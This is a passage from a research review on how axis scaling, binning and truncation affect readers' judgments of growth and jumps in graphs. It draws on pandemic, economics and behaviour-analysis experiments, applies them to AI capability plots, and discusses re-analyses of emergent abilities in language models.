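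The researchers found clear differences only after adjusting for other variables, which widened the gap in reopening dates to between 15 and 17 days. But those variables included whether people had answered the graph questions correctly, which the axis had affected. The adjusted figures therefore compare, for example, the one in ten readers who understood the fictional infection on a logarithmic axis with the nine in ten who understood it on a linear one. The first group may well be more numerate or more attentive, and the adjustment undoes the balance that random assignment had created.

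Without the adjustments, Romano's policy results look much like those of Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*. In early April 2020 they showed each of 2,500 Canadians a linear graph of the country's cases, a logarithmic one or no graph. The three groups gave essentially the same answers about whether they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected people to return to work. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds or had already seen many graphs of both kinds, but can't tell which explanation is right. Support also had little room to rise, because 54% of respondents gave the maximum score of 10. The survey didn't test comprehension, so its result is compatible with Romano's finding that many people misread the logarithmic graph.

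Ryan and Evers, in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, found that the choice of axis affected attitudes toward disease outbreaks. In one experiment, 265 participants looked at graphs for four countries and rated each outbreak on seven-point scales. The average rating for speed of growth was 5.3 with linear axes and 4.48 with logarithmic axes. For danger the averages were 5.85 and 5.67, and for the need for strict policies they were 5.42 and 5.16. The choice of axis did not affect participants' own plans to wear masks or keep their distance, but it did in a larger experiment with 891 participants. Ryan and Evers attribute the difference to wording, because the larger experiment asked whether people would do more or less than they were already doing.

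These results probably differ from Sevi's in large part because of the questions asked. Ryan and Evers asked for judgments about several countries, with the graph as the main source of information. Sevi and colleagues asked Canadians about a policy that was already shaping their daily lives and on which most held firm views. The effects Ryan and Evers found on danger and policy ratings were also small, at 0.18 and 0.26 of a point, and a survey in which half the respondents choose the maximum score could easily miss effects of that size.

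Ryan and Evers' results on accuracy are less clear. In two forecasting experiments, with 266 and 403 participants, they found no significant difference between the axes using the tests they had planned in advance. They argue that those tests handled extreme answers badly, and they found larger errors with logarithmic axes in a different analysis. Most predictions were too low with either axis (77% in one experiment and 72% in the other). In another experiment, 384 participants ranked three countries by how soon their cases would double. They did about equally well with either axis, even though a steeper line on a logarithmic axis means faster doubling.

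### Underestimating growth on linear axes

Long before the pandemic, psychologists were studying how people misjudge exponential growth. *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data* (Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas, 2024) summarises the early work. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people often underestimated exponential growth, whether they saw it as numbers or as a graph. In later experiments, teaching people about exponential growth or giving them immediate feedback on their predictions reduced the error, but familiarity with the subject did not. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) criticises a classic experiment from about that time as flawed research that scientists increasingly cited during the pandemic. Newer experiments have found the same pattern, however, so the evidence for the bias no longer depends on that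 experiment.

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth*, 2020). The estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as if people had replaced the curve with a straighter line. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) reports a similar pattern in forecasts. The median participant's predictions curved upward but were closer to a straight line than to the actual data.

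The invented AI company whose models managed tasks of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes shows how large this error can be. On a linear axis, extending the last segment of the line gives 448 minutes for the next model, while the fourfold trend gives 1,024. On a logarithmic axis, a reader can get 1,024 by extending the line with a ruler, without knowing anything about exponential growth.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, tested whether this advantage holds in practice. They explained linear and logarithmic axes to 122 volunteers, showed them the first 20 days of several fictional epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. The vertical axis ended either at 1,000, which suited the data shown, or at 10,000, as it might on a graph that also had to fit a more advanced outbreak. People underestimated most when the axis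 was linear and ended at 10,000. With a logarithmic axis, the range made no difference, and predictions were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day. But for the three fastest epidemics, a logarithmic axis was hardly better than a linear axis ending at 1,000.

In a plot of AI capability over time, one very strong new model can stretch a linear axis so far that a less advanced developer's steady exponential growth looks flat.

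Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend straight and exponential trends in scatterplots. People extended the straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, whether they answered by pointing to a position or naming a number. The researchers could explain the errors by assuming that people sometimes mistook an exponential curve for a quadratic one, which also bends upward but has a falling percentage growth rate. Errors were smaller with a logarithmic axis, with a smooth curve instead of noisy points, and among people who knew more mathematics. Capability plots usually show scattered points for individual models, so they resemble the noisy condition.

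### Describing the past and predicting the future

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues suspected that the results of earlier experiments disagreed because their tasks differed (*Is my visualization better than yours?*, 2023). They asked 95 students in Lithuania the same questions about a graph of fictional COVID-19 cases in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, drawn with either a linear or a logarithmic vertical axis.

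| Task | Correct, linear axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say in which of two periods cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which of two countries a third will resemble | 60% | 96% |

In the reading task, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis. The value there is √(100 × 1,000), or about 316, so the correct option was 300, but many students chose 500. In the last task, Czech cases were following the same steep path as Spain's, but later. On the linear graph, the Czech line still looked low, and 40% of students expected the Czech outbreak to resemble Finland's, which was much smaller.

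The students also predicted the number of Czech cases on day 10, for which the correct answer was 640. With a linear axis, students of foreign languages predicted 282 on average, and students of computer science predicted 414. With a logarithmic axis, both groups overestimated. Even people who extend a line correctly still have to convert its end point into a number, and they can make the same mistake there as in the reading task.

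This explains a good deal of the conflict between the other experiments. Menge and Romano mostly asked people to describe changes that had already happened, and people did much better with linear axes. Hutzler and Ciccione asked for predictions, and people did better with logarithmic axes. Romano's one-week forecast fits this pattern less well, since the linear group did better there too. But deaths in the United States were no longer growing exponentially by mid-April, and a week is short enough for a straight extension of the linear curve to work fairly well.

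### Picking out the odd curve

Robinson and colleagues used line-ups, a test that doesn't require viewers to read numbers. In each line-up, a viewer saw 20 small scatterplots and picked the one that looked most different. Nineteen came from the same underlying curve, and one came from a curve with a different amount of bend. All the curves started near 10 and ended near 100, so viewers couldn't find the odd one by its end points.

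In total, 311 people made 3,958 choices. They found the odd panel 47% of the time on linear axes and 65.3% on logarithmic ones, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Across combinations of curves, accuracy ranged from 3.3% to 91.6% on linear axes and from 46.6% to 89% on logarithmic ones.

The experiment used three amounts of bend, which gave six combinations. A logarithmic axis helped in four of them: when a strongly or slightly bent curve was hidden among moderately bent ones, and when a moderately or slightly bent curve was hidden among strongly bent ones. It made no difference when a strongly bent curve was among slightly bent ones, where it was easy to find on either axis. Viewers did worse with a logarithmic axis when looking for a moderately bent curve among slightly bent ones.

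The formula behind the curves explains that exception. Apart from random noise, each had the form

*y = α · e^(βx) + θ,*

where β is the exponential growth rate, α sets the starting size of the growing part and θ is a constant added to it. On a logarithmic axis, a positive θ bends the curve upward and a negative θ bends it downward. For the moderately bent curve θ was only about 3, which left it nearly straight. For the slightly bent one θ was about −27, which made it bend clearly downward. On linear axes, then, viewers were looking for a curve among near-straight lines, and on logarithmic axes for a near-straight line among curves. Robinson and colleagues note that earlier research had already found the second task harder.

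These results support using a logarithmic axis to check whether two exponential-looking trends have the same shape, particularly when the difference is subtle. They provide little evidence about whether viewers understand what a difference in shape means, since someone can pick out the odd panel without knowing that the axis is logarithmic.

### What carries over to AI researchers

AI researchers use logarithmic axes daily, so they may read them much better than the people in these experiments. The participants most like them were Melnik-Leroy's 48 computer science students. Before any teaching, these students did no better than the language students, although they were more confident and rated their own mathematics higher. In the reading task on the logarithmic axis, 35% of them chose the right value, compared with 50% of the language students. With about 24 students in each group, this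 difference could be due to chance.

The computer science students improved much more than the language students after two slides explaining the axis. Their accuracy in the reading task rose to 89%, while the language students reached 58%. On the question of when cases had risen more, both groups started at 42%, and the computer science students rose to 96% and the language students to 73%. Part of the improvement may have come from the second graph's extra labels and gridlines, and from seeing the same questions again. Still, it suggests that technically trained people have the knowledge they need but don't always use it unless something reminds them. Daily use might serve as that reminder, though the senior ecologists did no better than the junior ones.

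Teaching was less effective with the general public. Ryan and Evers showed some of their participants a video of under two minutes about logarithmic graphs. Among the 739 people in the main analysis, the video reduced the effect of the axis on ratings of growth and danger but did not remove it. In another experiment, only 43% of participants could identify the main feature of a logarithmic graph after seeing an explanation of linear and logarithmic graphs at the end. Officials and journalists who read AI capability plots may be more like these participants than like the researchers who drew the plots.

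Menge's team tested only log–log graphs, leaving out graphs with a single logarithmic axis to keep the survey manageable. Their results are most relevant to plots of pretraining loss against compute, which often use logarithmic scales on both axes. Plots of time horizons against release date have the same form as the COVID-19 graphs, with a logarithmic vertical axis and ordinary dates on the horizontal axis. None of these experiments used the typical plot of benchmark scores against scale, in which only the horizontal axis is logarithmic.

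Readers could easily make this error with time horizons. A point halfway between 10 and 100 hours on a logarithmic axis represents about 32 hours, but someone who reads the axis as linear will say 55. If time horizons double every 3.5 months, that mistake overstates progress by almost three months.

The percentages from the pandemic experiments don't carry over to AI capability charts, and neither do the effects on worry or policy support, because they depended on the disease, the date and what people already believed. AI researchers may also have an advantage in how they describe growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) reports an experiment in which people underestimated exponential growth much less when they learned its doubling time instead of its percentage growth rate. The 227 participants were students outside science and engineering, but researchers who describe time horizons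 as doubling every few months already use the format that worked better.

In an earlier version of their article, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, Ryan and Evers recommend that logarithmic graphs for wider audiences appear with an explanation and a linear graph of the same data whenever possible. Romano and colleagues considered testing the two graphs together but decided against it, partly because they expected people to rely on the linear graph and ignore the logarithmic one. If they are right, showing both would help people see how much has changed but would do little to stop them underestimating what comes next.

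## Experiments on detecting jumps and judging their size

The experiments on logarithmic axes asked people to read values, compare growth and make forecasts. The best evidence on whether people can detect a jump in a graph comes from economics, where many findings depend on spotting one. Psychologists and visualization researchers have mostly studied how large a change looks. The two lines of research seem to conflict on whether stretching the vertical axis affects people's judgments.

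### A test with known answers

Economists often estimate a policy's effect by looking for a jump at the point where the policy starts to apply. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to everyone who scores at least 70 on an entrance exam. Students who score 69 and 71 are much alike, so if graduation rates jump at 70, the scholarship is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. The usual graph divides the exam scores into narrow ranges, or bins, and shows the graduation rate in each bin as one dot.

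Korting, Lieberman and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Inference and Graphical Representation in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, tested how the way such graphs are drawn affects whether people see a jump. To create realistic data in which they knew the size of any jump, they randomly picked 11 of 110 papers published in leading economics journals between 1999 and 2017. For each paper, they fitted a flexible curve to the real data on each side of the threshold, then slid the right-hand curve up or down until the two met. They added random noise about as large as the noise in the original data. They then vertically shifted all the data right of the threshold by 0, 0.19, 0.32, 0.54, 0.9 or 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise (roughly, how far a single observation typically falls from the curve).

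To check that the simulations were realistic, the researchers hid a graph of each paper's real data among 19 simulated ones. They couldn't pick out the real graph for eight of the 11 papers. One of the three real graphs they did pick out had time on the horizontal axis, and its neighbouring values tended to move together, while the simulated noise was independent from one observation to the next. Neighbouring values in AI time trends may well move together too, since successive models from one company often share code and training data.

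The participants were current and former Cornell University students, staff and local residents. They watched a video tutorial, practised with feedback and then judged 11 graphs, one based on each paper. Two of the graphs had no jump, but the researchers told participants only that all, some or none of the graphs might have one. For each answer, participants could take a guaranteed 20 cents or bet on being right, which paid 40 cents if they were. Each person saw only one style of graph, and the researchers recruited up to 88 people per style. The four main rounds produced 1,243 completed sessions.

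The styles differed in bin width, bin spacing (equal widths or equal numbers of observations), whether they included fitted trend lines, whether a vertical line marked the threshold, and whether the vertical axis covered the software's default range or twice that range.

### Bin width mattered more than the axis

The first round compared bin widths and axis ranges. The last column below shows how often people missed a jump of 0.32 standard deviations, a typical size in the original papers.

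| Style of graph | False positives | Jumps missed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow bins, default axis | 5.5% | 63.4% |
| Narrow bins, doubled axis | 3.6% | 69.2% |
| Wide bins, default axis | 25.7% | 46.1% |
| Wide bins, doubled axis | 19.8% | 52.0% |

Wide bins made people see more jumps, both real and imaginary, probably because averaging hides the noise. If a bin holds 16 times as many observations, random variation in its average is a quarter as large, so the dots form a tidy line and any gap between them stands out. With narrow bins the dots are scattered, and a reader can judge whether the gap at the threshold is larger than the other gaps.

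Doubling the axis range produced slightly fewer false positives and slightly more misses with both bin widths, as expected if flatter graphs make people more cautious, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Korting and colleagues tested axis range only in this first round, a pilot that was not pre-registered, whereas the effect of bin width appeared in three rounds. The evidence that axis range doesn't matter is therefore weaker than the evidence that bin width does. They also point out that a large enough axis range would make any of their jumps disappear.

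Fitted trend lines had an inconsistent effect. In the third round, adding them to graphs with narrow bins raised false positives from 3.6% to 17.9%. In the fourth round, the same change lowered them from 7.3% to 5.4%. The researchers conclude that trend lines don't always mislead people but make their judgments less predictable. Bin spacing and the vertical line at the threshold had no clear effect.

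When the curve was rising on both sides of the threshold, people's miss rate was 11 percentage points higher for downward jumps than for upward ones. On a plot of rising AI scores, a real drop may therefore be easier to overlook than an equally large gain.

A jump also had to be large relative to the noise before most people noticed it. Statisticians usually call an estimate significant when it is about twice its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. In these experiments, the share of people who reported a jump reached 80% only when the jump was more than four times its standard error. Many readers would therefore miss a jump that comfortably passes a conventional significance test.

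Korting and colleagues planned for 72 people per group in this part of the research, according to the study's registration, *A Study on Graphical Representation* (Korting, 2019). They found that people could detect kinks at a much lower threshold, but participants also reported kinks in roughly 15% to 20% of the graphs that had none, mainly when a smooth curve peaked at the marked point. People could similarly mistake a smooth acceleration in a capability trend for a trend break.

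### Experts and statistical tests

The researchers also recruited 143 experts in economics and related fields, of whom 95 saw graphs in the recommended style, with narrow bins and no fit lines. These experts reported a jump in 7.9% of the graphs that had none, compared with about 5% for lay participants who saw the same style, but they missed slightly fewer of the smallest jumps. The other 48 experts saw wide bins and, like the lay participants, made many more false positives.

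Experts only partly predicted which graphs would work best for other people. Most favoured narrow bins with fit lines, although fit lines had sometimes caused extra false positives. They also expected wide bins to do worst even for large jumps, but people missed the fewest large jumps with wide bins. An expert's own accuracy made little difference to these predictions. Researchers who choose a plotting style because it seems clear to them may therefore be wrong about its effect on readers.

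Korting and colleagues then ran several statistical tests on the data behind the experts' graphs. Three of them fit straight lines to the data near the threshold and measure the gap between the lines. If the true curve bends, straight lines can create a gap that isn't there. The usual test, based on Imbens and Kalyanaraman's method, doesn't correct for this error. Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik's method estimates the error and removes it, while Armstrong and Kolesár's method allows for the largest error that a plausible bend could cause. All the tests had a target false positive rate of 5%.

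| Method | False positives | Jumps of 0.32 missed | Jumps of all sizes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' eyes | 7.9% | 53.7% | 33.6% |
| Imbens and Kalyanaraman | 22.6% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik | 13.2% | 34.2% | 21.9% |
| Armstrong and Kolesár | 5.8% | 50.0% | 32.1% |

The experts did about as well as the most conservative test. The other two tests missed far fewer jumps, partly because they reported jumps more readily. But even when the researchers made these two tests strict enough to match the experts' false positive rate, the tests missed fewer moderate jumps than the experts did. Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik's test may also be better than the table suggests, since its false positive rate was only 7.0% in a larger simulation.

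Looking at the graph was still useful alongside a test. When a real jump was hard to see, the tests tended to miss it too, but the experts' false positives had no clear link to those of the tests. The false positive rate fell to 2.6% when a jump was counted only if both an expert and Imbens and Kalyanaraman's test reported it.

Experts were worse at judging how large a jump was. Imbens and Kalyanaraman's method estimated the size more accurately than the experts did for all 11 data sources.

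Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms if real jumps are rare. Suppose 10 out of 100 graphs contain a jump, with the same mix of sizes as in the experiment. The experts would find between six and seven of the 10 real jumps and report jumps in about seven of the other 90 graphs, so just over half of the jumps they reported would be false.

### Behaviour analysts and graphs with few points

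Behaviour analysts make similar judgments from much less data. They treat problems such as self-injury. They record one person's behaviour session by session and usually judge by eye whether it changed with treatment. In an ABAB design, the analyst records a baseline (A), introduces the treatment (B), withdraws it and introduces it again. The analyst therefore knows in advance where a change might occur, as in the economists' graphs.

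In *The Impact of Ordinate Scaling On the Visual Analysis of Single-Case Data*, Dart and Radley (2017) showed 32 experts eight ABAB data sets, two each with no, small, moderate and large effects. Each data set appeared on four graphs that differed only in the vertical axis. The narrower the axis range, the less accurate the experts were and the more they overestimated the effects. *Generalized Linear Mixed Effects Modeling (GLMM) of Functional Analysis Graphical Construction Elements* (Dowdy, Prime and Peltier, 2024) reports the false positive rates from that experiment as 4.7% when the axis ended at 80% and 21.9% when it ended at 40%.

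That seems to directly contradict Korting's result, but it rests on few judgments. If 32 experts each judged two data sets with no effect, there were 64 such judgments for each axis, and the percentages correspond to 3 and 14 false positives. Even so, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The proportions of a graph can have a similar effect to its axis range. Radley, Dart and Wright (2018), in *The Effect of Data Points Per X- To Y-Axis Ratio*, studied a measure that also takes account of how tightly the points are packed:

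*ratio = (width ÷ height) ÷ number of points that fit along the horizontal axis.*

A plot that is 1.6 times as wide as it is tall has a ratio of 0.16 (1.6 divided by 10) if it has room for 10 points, and 0.08 if it has room for 20. Experts judged the same effects to be larger when the ratio was lower, so Radley and colleagues recommend a ratio of at least 0.14, which limits a plot of this shape to 11 points. If a chart of AI models stays the same size as its author adds new releases, its ratio will gradually fall below 0.14 and the changes on it will look steeper.

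Dowdy and colleagues tested the ratio on a different task. They asked 59 certified behaviour analysts to use graphs comparing several conditions to identify what was driving a person's problem behaviour, such as a wish for attention or for escape from demands. Each of eight data sets appeared at ratios of 0.06, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. In their discussion, Dowdy and colleagues first say that the ratio appeared to affect whether analysts agreed with a formal decision rule, and later that it did not appear to affect their interpretation. The data set clearly made a large difference, with agreement below 25% on three data sets and above 60% on the other five.

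This experiment provides little evidence about accuracy. The researchers generated the data with a random number generator and used the formal rule to define the correct answer. An analyst who disagreed with the rule was not necessarily wrong, because there was no real behaviour to explain.

Trained analysts often disagree about the same graph. In *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs* (Lanovaz and Hranchuk, 2021), five experts judged 1,024 simulated graphs and on average agreed on only 75% of them. Machine-learning models were more consistent and balanced false positives and misses better. Dowdy and colleagues cite a review of many studies that found average agreement of 76%, and an experiment in which 108 attentive analysts with doctorates were right 63% of the time.

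Formal rules can help analysts agree. In another experiment that Dowdy and colleagues describe, agreement was 73% to 80% when analysts had a visual aid on the graph, and 92% to 98% when they also had training in using it. Kubina, King and colleagues (2022), in *Slope Identification and Decision Making*, found that 51 behaviour analysts agreed more about trends and treatment decisions when they used graphs with a logarithmic vertical axis. But those graphs also displayed the growth rate as a number, which may explain much of the increase in agreement.

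Researchers now disagree about how much weight to give visual judgment. According to *A tutorial for software options to aid in assessing functional relations*, the first standards for such studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, which evaluates education research, used visual analysis to decide whether there was an effect and then measured its size separately. The latest version covers only the measurement, and some researchers have objected to the removal of visual analysis.

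### Truncated axes and judged size

A truncated axis exaggerates differences most obviously on a bar chart, where readers expect a bar twice as tall to stand for twice as much. If the axis starts at *b* instead of zero and the smaller value is *x*, the percentage difference between the bars' heights is too large by a factor of

*x ÷ (x − b).*

For benchmark scores of 72% and 78% on an axis that starts at 70%, the factor is 72 ÷ 2 = 36. The second score is about 8% higher than the first, but its bar is four times as tall, or 300% taller.

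Such graphs are common even in leading scientific journals. Lin and Landry, in *Quantifying Data Distortion in Bar Graphs in Biological Research*, examined 3,387 biology articles published in 2023. Of those with bar graphs, 29% had at least one in which the bars' areas weren't proportional to their values. The most common fault was a nonzero baseline, which exaggerated percentage differences by a factor of 2.7. Bars on logarithmic axes understated differences by a factor of 4.6. These figures describe the geometry of the graphs, so they don't show how much readers were misled.

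In *Truncating the Y-Axis*, Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019) ran three experiments on how a truncated vertical axis affects readers' judgments. In the first, 40 people saw bar charts and line charts whose vertical axis started at 0%, 25% or 50%, and rated on a five-point scale how different the first and last values were or how quickly the values were changing. Starting the axis at 25% instead of 0%, which makes every slope a third steeper, raised the average rating by 0.36 points. Starting it at 50% raised ratings further.

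Truncated axes exaggerated differences about as much in line charts as in bar charts. Many guides to graph design allow truncated axes on line charts because readers judge lines by position and angle, not length. That may be a good reason to allow them, but most AI capability plots use lines or points, and researchers can't rely on this exception to protect readers from exaggeration.

Visual warnings about a truncated axis didn't reliably help either. In the second experiment, 32 people saw ordinary truncated bar charts, charts with a visible break in the axis and the bars, and charts whose bars faded out at the bottom to suggest that they continued. Ratings for the three designs did not differ significantly, although the result was borderline and the sample was small. Correll and colleagues didn't test a written warning or a second graph with the full axis, either of which might work better.

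The third experiment tested whether people were failing to read the axis. Before giving a rating, 25 participants typed in the values of the first and last bars. Their estimates of the change were about equally accurate wherever the axis started, but they still rated the change as larger when the axis was truncated. People can therefore read the numbers correctly and still be influenced by how steep the graph looks, so printing exact scores beside the points on a plot of AI evaluation results may not correct the impression the plot gives.

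### When truncation improves accuracy

An axis that starts at zero can mislead readers too. Correll and colleagues reproduce a chart of global temperatures tweeted by the magazine *National Review*. Its axis started at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which made the warming trend almost invisible. The same problem can occur when AI benchmark scores approach the maximum. A rise from 98% to 99% halves a model's error rate but takes up only a hundredth of an axis that runs from 0% to 100%.

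In *Graph Construction*, Witt (2019) looked for a y-axis range that makes small effects look small and large effects look large. In five experiments, each with 9 to 20 students, the students viewed graphs of simulated memory-test scores for two groups. One group averaged 50 points and the other up to 8 points less, with a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. Students classified each difference as none, small, medium or big. The correct answers followed a psychology convention under which a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is big.

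Students judged the same data plotted with three different axis ranges. When the axis covered the full range from 0 to 100, they classified 86% of the effects as small or nonexistent. When it covered only the narrowest range that fit the data, they called 49% of the effects big, including many that were not. They were most accurate and least biased when the axis covered between one and two standard deviations.

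Witt recommends a y-axis range of about 1.5 standard deviations, or 15 points for these data. A big difference of 8 points then fills just over half the height of the graph, and a small difference of 3 points fills a fifth. On the full 100-point axis, they would fill 8% and 3%.

Applying this rule to AI benchmarks would require deciding which standard deviation to use. Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 1 point when the same test is repeated, while the scores of competing models have a standard deviation of 15 points. An axis based on repeated tests would span 1.5 points, and a 1-point gain would fill two thirds of it. An axis based on competing models would span 22.5 points, and the same gain would be barely visible. The narrower range would suit a reader who wants to know whether the gain is more than noise, and the wider range would suit one who wants to know whether it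 matters competitively, but neither shows whether the gain makes a model more dangerous.

### Why stretching can change one judgment and not the other

Korting's participants could compare the gap at the threshold with the scatter of the dots around it. Stretching the axis enlarges both equally. Suppose a score jumps by 6 points and scores typically vary by 2 points from one model to the next. On a graph 10 centimetres tall with an axis from 0 to 100, the jump is 6 millimetres high and the typical variation is 2 millimetres. If the axis runs from 50 to 100, they are 12 and 4 millimetres. The jump is three times as large as the variation on both graphs, so both provide the same evidence of whether there is a jump, but its doubled height on the second may influence judgments of its size.

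Correll and colleagues showed people only two or three values, with no scatter for comparison, and asked only about size. Witt added error bars in one experiment but, like Correll and colleagues, asked about size. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with Korting's.

Dart and Radley's false positives are harder to explain, because their graphs did show variation from session to session. One possible explanation is that experts rated the size of an effect on a scale that started at no effect. If a narrow axis makes every change look larger, some chance fluctuations will look large enough to count as a small effect. The experts also had far fewer points for judging normal variation. Finally, the experiments changed the axis in different directions and by different amounts. Korting's team doubled a range that already fitted the data well, while Dart and Radley cut off part of the possible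 range.

Moderate stretching probably has little effect on whether readers detect a jump when a graph has many points and they know where to look. When a graph has few points, making a change look larger can lead readers to see a jump that isn't there.

Unlike changing the axis range, switching to a logarithmic axis doesn't stretch the whole graph equally. It can make a jump at the top of the range harder to distinguish from the noise at the bottom. We can't infer what happens in that case from Korting's result on axis range.

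### How AI capability plots differ

Each dot on the economists' graphs averaged many observations, and the graphs showed data on both sides of the threshold. A dot on a plot of AI capabilities usually represents one model, and the plot may have only a dozen dots. The most disputed point is often the newest, which has no later data to its right. A behaviour analyst can also withdraw a treatment to see whether the old behaviour returns, but nobody can rerun a year of AI research without its latest breakthrough.

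AI plots also have no threshold marked in advance, so readers can look for a jump anywhere. Suppose a plot has 11 models and a reader has a 5% chance of seeing a false jump in each of the 10 gaps between them. If those chances are independent, the reader has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of seeing at least one false jump. Readers who judge the overall shape may make fewer errors, but the 5% rate from the economics experiment doesn't apply to the whole plot.

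Uneven gaps between releases also make jumps harder to judge. If a company releases one model three months after the last and the next one nine months later, steady progress will produce a gain three times as large the second time. On a bar chart that lists models in order of release, the second gain looks like a jump. A time axis spaces the models correctly, but the reader then has to compare slopes instead of heights. Korting's finding that bin spacing made no clear difference doesn't apply here, because it concerned two ways of grouping plentiful data.

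### Testing AI researchers directly

None of these experiments showed capability data to AI researchers. The economists' false positive rate was no lower than the lay participants', which gives some reason to expect that expertise wouldn't protect AI researchers from false positives. But AI researchers know the benchmarks, the companies and the history behind a plot, and that knowledge could correct a misleading impression or encourage them to see what they already believe.

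Researchers could adapt Korting's design to test this. They would start with real series, such as benchmark scores or time horizons, and simulate new ones with the same number of models, the same uneven gaps between them and the same tendency for neighbouring results to move together. Some series would contain a jump, some a trend break, some a smooth acceleration and some none of these. The change would come at a different place in each series, sometimes at the last model. As in the economics study, the researchers could check the simulated plots by hiding real ones among them.

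Each participant would see a data series in one plotting style, and other participants would see the same series in another. The most useful comparisons would be between linear and logarithmic vertical axes, full and truncated ranges, and plots with and without a fitted trend line. Removing company and model names from half the plots would show how much participants rely on outside knowledge. Participants should include officials and journalists as well as AI researchers, because all three groups act on these plots.

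The questions would need to measure detection and judgments of size separately, because someone could detect every jump and still recommend the wrong schedule for safety tests after misjudging how large the jumps were. Participants would first say whether anything had changed and where. They would then estimate how many years of earlier progress the change equaled, predict the next model's score, and say whether a developer should bring forward its next round of safety tests.

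The experiment would not have to be very large. About 140 judgments per plotting style, all of series in which nothing had changed, would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false positives from 5% to 15%. If each person judged four such series, each style would need somewhat more than 35 people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about three times as many judgments.

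## Re-analyses of jumps in language-model results

Wei and colleagues' 2022 plots of emergent abilities showed language models scoring at chance over a wide range of sizes, then doing much better past a certain size. Other researchers have since re-analyzed the results using different metrics, larger tests and different axes, and some of the jumps disappeared while others remained. Even an improvement that turns out to be smooth may have been impossible to forecast from the smaller models, so sharpness and predictability need separate tests.

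### The plots behind the claim

The main evidence was eight plots of score against training compute, covering five families of models. Four plots showed tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. These tasks were arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The other four plots covered truthfulness, directions in a grid described in text, the meaning of a word in context, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

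In the last four plots, only the largest model in a family rose clearly above chance, often after a wide gap in training compute. The largest GPT-3 model used 14 times as much compute as the next largest. For DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, the factors were 43 and 66. A single high point after such a gap could be a jump, a trend break or the visible part of an acceleration.

The word-meaning test shows how a flat line can mislead experts. GPT-3 stayed at chance level even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change of architecture. GPT-3's developers had mistaken failure at the sizes they tested for evidence of a flaw in the approach.

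The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues mention PaLM's better training data as a possible reason.

They also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by the shape of their curves. They listed 58 as improving smoothly, 25 as emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and others as emergent with PaLM. Two of the researchers judged the curves by eye and acknowledged that "near chance" was subjective. Their smooth list includes a task about the periodic table that critics of emergence later used as an example of a published emergent ability.

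### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the metric. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent. A metric that gives credit only for a perfect answer then records success with probability

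*p × p × … × p = pⁿ.*

The table shows the result for 30 steps. Its last column gives the chance that a model gets every question wrong on a 100-question test.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task | Chance of scoring 0 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 88% |
| 85% | 0.8% | 46% |
| 90% | 4% | 1% |
| 95% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 74% | under 0.1% |

When a model's per-step accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, its error rate halves, but its exact-match score barely rises. Increasing per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% then raises the exact-match score from 4% to 74%.

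To turn this into a scale plot, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model's loss per token (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a digit) falls as a power of its size *N*. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss), so the probability of getting all *n* right is

*accuracy = e^(−n · loss), where loss = (N/c)^α and α is negative.*

This formula produces a long flat stretch and then a climb, much like the published plots, but it limits how sharp the climb can be. Accuracy is 10% when *n* · loss is 2.3 and 90% when it is 0.105, so the loss must fall 22-fold for accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%, whatever the length of the answer. A longer answer moves the climb to larger models but does not make it steeper on a logarithmic size axis.

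If loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size, raising exact-match accuracy from 10% to 90% takes about four and a half tenfold increases. Going from 0.1% to 10% is quicker because it needs only a threefold fall in loss. Exact-match scoring can therefore explain why scores start rising after a long flat stretch, but it can't explain a jump from near zero to near perfect between models of neighbouring sizes unless the loss on that task is also falling very fast.

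Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, because some questions are harder than others and errors cluster. They use it as an approximation and check it against real results.

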